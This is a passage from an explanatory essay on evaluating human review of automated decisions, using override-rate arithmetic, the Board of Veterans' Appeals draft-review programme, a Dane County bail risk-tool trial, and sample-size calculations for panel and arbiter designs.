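Legislators have reason to avoid a numerical standard, because the correct answer is often unknown when the reviewer decides, and a target for errors caught would reward her for marking correct decisions as errors. The rules instead regulate conditions that should help her decide well, such as her powers and training.

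None of these rules favours a panel over an individual. Article 22 requires human intervention but doesn't specify how many people, and even Article 14(5) calls for two confirmations rather than a vote. The EDPS lists collective decision-making among proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux because it can reduce individual bias, but warns that a group is not necessarily more competent. Under the EU rules, an organisation whose panel outperforms its best official could generally let the panel decide. An Arizona insurer could ask three doctors to vote on each proposed denial, but a medical director would still have to review the denial and exercise her own judgement, even if the three were right more often than she was.

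## How to measure whether a review tier works

The easiest figure to collect about a reviewer is how often she overrides the decisions she checks, but a low override rate may mean either that the decisions were good or that she wasn't paying attention. Suppose two agencies each use software to decide 1,000 claims, and a reviewer at each overrides 10 of the decisions, 9 of them correctly. Both reviewers have an override rate of 1% and an override accuracy of 90%. If the software got 10 claims wrong at the first agency and 100 at the second, the first reviewer missed 1 error and the second missed 91.

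If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

An organisation that knows only its override rate can't interpret that rate or explain a change in it. In December 2021 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced software that helps staff gather evidence for disability claims. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the senior staff who review disputed decisions have sent back a growing share of them since then. The VA denies that the software is to blame. The software may be causing more errors, but the reviewers may also have become stricter. The mix of claims changed too, because a 2022 law added millions of claims about toxic exposure, according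 to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*. Meanwhile, the VA reported that its accuracy in processing claims had risen to 94.02%, according to MeriTalk.

### Four measures from 1,000 cases

To tell these explanations apart, an organisation needs to know the right answer for some of the decisions its reviewer upheld and some she reversed. In the hypothetical table below, software has decided 1,000 disability claims, a reviewer has checked them all, and somebody has later established the right answer to each.

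| The software's decision | Claims | Reversed by the reviewer | Upheld by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Rightly refused | 340 | 5 | 335 |
| Wrongly paid | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Rightly paid | 560 | 30 | 530 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 915 |

The override rate is 8.5%. The table also gives four more useful measures:

- The *share of errors caught* is the number of wrong decisions she reversed divided by all wrong decisions: 50/100, or 50%.
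- The *share of correct decisions wrongly reversed* is 35/900, or 3.9%.
- *Override accuracy* is the share of her reversals that were right: 50/85, or 59%.
- The *net change in cost-weighted error* is the total cost of the errors after her review minus their cost before it.

For the last measure, suppose a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Before the review, the total harm from errors was (60 × 3) + 40 = 220. Afterwards there were 70 wrongful refusals (40 that she missed and 30 that she created) and 15 wrongful payments, for a total of (70 × 3) + 15 = 225. She reduced the number of errors from 100 to 85 but slightly increased the total harm to claimants and the agency, because she removed mostly wrongful payments and created mostly wrongful refusals. Her review reduces the total harm only if a wrongful refusal is less than 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

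An agency also has to repeat these measurements when its software changes. Suppose a new version gets only 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the same reviewer still catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 3.9% of the correct decisions. She now corrects 10 errors and creates about 38. Her override accuracy falls from 59% to 21%, although she is as skilled and careful as before, and her review raises the number of errors from 20 to 48.

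### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who disagree with the VA's decisions about their benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can reverse the Board's decision or *remand* it (send it back for the Board to decide again).

In 1998 the Board added another check: a team of full-time attorneys read randomly selected draft opinions for legal errors before the Board issued them. When the attorneys found an error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

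Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, tested whether the Board's review of drafts worked, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review team. The Board chose 5–10% of drafts for review at random, so these should otherwise have been like the rest. Any difference in what happened to the two groups would therefore be an effect of the review.

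Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court reversed or remanded both at about the same rate. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

The number of memos may explain part of it. In most years the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91–95%. At 94%, the attorneys would have flagged 60 of every 1,000 drafts. Suppose the court would have returned 75% of appealed decisions without the review, and the judges corrected all 60 flagged drafts so well that the court returned none of them. If veterans appealed flagged and unflagged decisions at the same rate, the court would still have returned 70.5% of appealed decisions.

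### How the accuracy rate worked against correction

The attorneys flagged so few drafts partly because the Board also used their reviews to calculate its accuracy rate, the share of sampled drafts without a recorded error. Each memo could improve a veteran's decision, but it also lowered this rate, which the Board published and presented to Congress. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), adds that such performance measures affected the Board's funding. A team trying to protect the accuracy rate would flag only indefensible drafts, whereas preventing remands would require flagging every draft that the court might reject. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's ineffectiveness was likely "by design".

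SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, written by two of the researchers, describes how lenient the reviews were. The attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) warn in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* that appealed cases can be a misleading sample, as they were for Medicare Advantage denials. For example, the Board of Veterans' Appeals might make 1,000 decisions, 60 of them bad. If veterans appealed all 60 bad decisions and 20 good ones, and the court returned only the bad ones, the Board would lose 75% of its appeals despite being 94% accurate.

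But that explanation doesn't fit this case. If the attorneys had been flagging the 60 bad decisions, the court would rarely have returned a decision they had passed, yet it returned most of the passed decisions it saw. The attorneys and the court must have been applying different standards.

Neither the accuracy rate nor the court's remand rate measures how many veterans the Board wrongly refused. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand were that the Board had explained its findings inadequately, and a veteran whose case goes back for a better explanation may lose again.

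### What auditors found later

The Board was still reviewing random drafts when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme. Curda (2023) presented the results to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*. In the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. They counted only mistakes that the Board considered "undebatable", and only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed. From 2019 to 2022, the court wholly or partly remanded over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

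According to the Board, its annual accuracy rate had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences in which drafts the attorneys sampled. It doesn't cover the choice to ignore debatable errors, which could have had a much larger effect.

Judges could reject the attorneys' advice, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

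The attorneys read about 300 drafts a month, while the Board issued around 100,000 decisions a year. If 8% of those drafts contained errors and the judges fixed them all, the programme would correct about 290 decisions a year, or 0.3% of the total. The programme could still be valuable if the Board used it to learn why particular mistakes recur and then prevented them, but officials told GAO they had not fully analysed the causes.

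The Board has since changed some of this, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. More than one official now helps calculate the accuracy rate, and judges must say in writing whether they accept the attorneys' feedback. The Board reported that judges rejected 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. That could mean the feedback was excellent, or that judges accepted it because doing so was the quickest way to finish the form.

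The figure may also have the wrong denominator. At the earlier rate of sampling, the attorneys would have read about 2,100 drafts in those seven months and found errors in about 170. But 0.35% of 170 memos is less than one memo. If the Board instead divided by all the drafts reviewed, the judges rejected about seven of the 170 memos, or 4%. That would fit what officials had told GAO earlier, that judges asked the team to reconsider about one error a month.

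The Board of Veterans' Appeals refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that this would threaten their independence. GAO had first asked the VA in 2002 for a system to assess consistency, along with a sounder accuracy rate, according to its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). GAO lists all four of its 2023 recommendations as open. A December 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, would require the Board's annual report to identify the factors that lead to remands.

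### Measuring errors that nobody can see

The Board could have asked better reviewers to re-examine its decisions. A bail court can never complete a table like the one for the 1,000 disability claims, because re-reading files doesn't show what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

Random assignment can still show whether a change in the process reduced errors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes the method. For example, a court could randomly divide 2,000 defendants into two equal groups and show the judge a risk tool's recommendations for only one group.

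| | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and offended | 120 | 105 |
| Released, and did not offend | 580 | 575 |
| Detained | 300 | 320 |

With the tool, 15 fewer released defendants offended. To find the change in needless detentions, let *N* be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone released 580 of those people, so she needlessly detained *N* − 580. With the tool, she needlessly detained *N* − 575, which is 5 more whatever *N* is. The tool therefore prevented 15 offences but caused 5 more needless detentions, which is an improvement unless a needless detention is more than three times as bad as an offence.

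This method gives the change in each kind of error but not the total, so the court still wouldn't know how many people it needlessly detained. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which might not be true if she told them about it, and that seeing recommendations in some cases doesn't change how she decides the others. If she learned from the tool and applied what she learned to every case, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

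The same data can partly show how the tool would perform without a judge. Among the people the tool would have released, the court knows whether those the judge also released went on to offend, but not whether those she detained would have. If she detained 80 of them, between 0 and 80 would have offended, which gives a best and a worst case for the tool. The range is narrow if the judge and the tool usually agree.

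### The trial in Dane County

The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets a person go without depositing money. In a random half of the cases, she saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missed court dates and new crimes.

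Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change how often she was wrong about who would commit a new crime. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the recommendation would have limited it to people with many risk factors, and would have lowered her error rate by just one percentage point.

If the tool had made the decisions alone, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It was generally unclear which of them would release more people who went on to commit new crimes. The overall comparison therefore depends on how the two errors are weighed. The data clearly show that the judge did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they did not show the tool to be better at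 any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts as the tool, also imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge.

These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them to illustrate the method. With about 945 cases in each half, the trial could easily have missed a change of two percentage points in the judge's error rate. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them.

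### Testing reviewers without waiting for outcomes

An organisation can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by mixing *seeded errors*, decisions it knows to be wrong, into their ordinary cases. If it also includes decisions it knows to be right, it can measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions reversed. The results come quickly and don't depend on anyone's later behaviour. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%.

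People can seed only the kinds of error they already know about, so a reviewer who notices every missing document may still overlook a mistake that nobody has thought of. If seeded cases look artificial, reviewers may also recognise them and take more care than usual. The software fault in Allegheny County was a better test in this respect, because it produced realistic errors in live cases and nobody knew a test was under way. An organisation that seeds errors has to remove them before they affect anyone.

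Blind second reads, which some breast screening services already use, can also be used to evaluate the reviewers. When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of cases, their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be far higher if they often make the same mistakes, because those cases don't show up as disagreements. Blind second reads are therefore a good way to test consistency and to check whether a reviewer has been copying the other's decisions, but they don't measure accuracy well.

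Auditors can look for those shared errors in a random sample of agreed cases. They need more time or better information than the original reviewers had, or they may repeat the same mistakes. They also need to check the overrides to calculate all four measures. In the example of 1,000 disability claims, they might examine all 85 overrides and a random 100 of the 915 upheld decisions. If they find errors in 5 of the 100, they would estimate that the reviewer missed about 46 errors and caught 52%. But 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 11.3%, so she could have caught anywhere from 33% to 77% of the errors. Measuring missed errors precisely takes many more audited cases than most managers would expect. The auditors' standard also matters as much as their number, as the veterans' programme illustrates.

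### Comparing a panel with a panel and an arbiter

None of these tests shows whether an arbiter improves on a panel. To find out, an organisation could randomly assign cases to a panel of three, a panel of three with a final arbiter, or a panel of three with an extra ordinary member. Without the last group, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the arbiter's authority from that of an extra look at each case. Several arbiters would have to take part, since a trial with only one would mainly measure that person's ability.

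Such a trial needs a large number of cases if errors are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates.

| Change in the error rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
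| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 1% to 0.9% | 148,000 |

A trial needs roughly four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers, the Swedish MASAI trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group instead of 53,000. Few courts, employers or research funders will ever have enough cases to detect a small change in a rare error this way.

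A design that needs fewer cases has the panel record its decision before the arbiter sees the case. Auditors then need to check only the cases where the arbiter overrides the panel, because the two decisions are the same in all the others. Suppose the arbiter corrects 3 errors in every 1,000 cases and creates 1, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.8%. Detecting this would take about 7,900 cases, compared with 70,000 across two randomised groups, and auditors would have to establish the right answer in only about 31 of the 7,900.

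Comparing decisions in this way leaves out any effect the arbiter has on the panel. If panel members make less effort because she will review their decisions, she will get credit for correcting errors she indirectly caused. Only a randomised comparison with panels that have no arbiter can detect that. An organisation with too few cases for such a trial could at least plant the same errors in the work of both kinds of panel and check whether those with an arbiter catch fewer.
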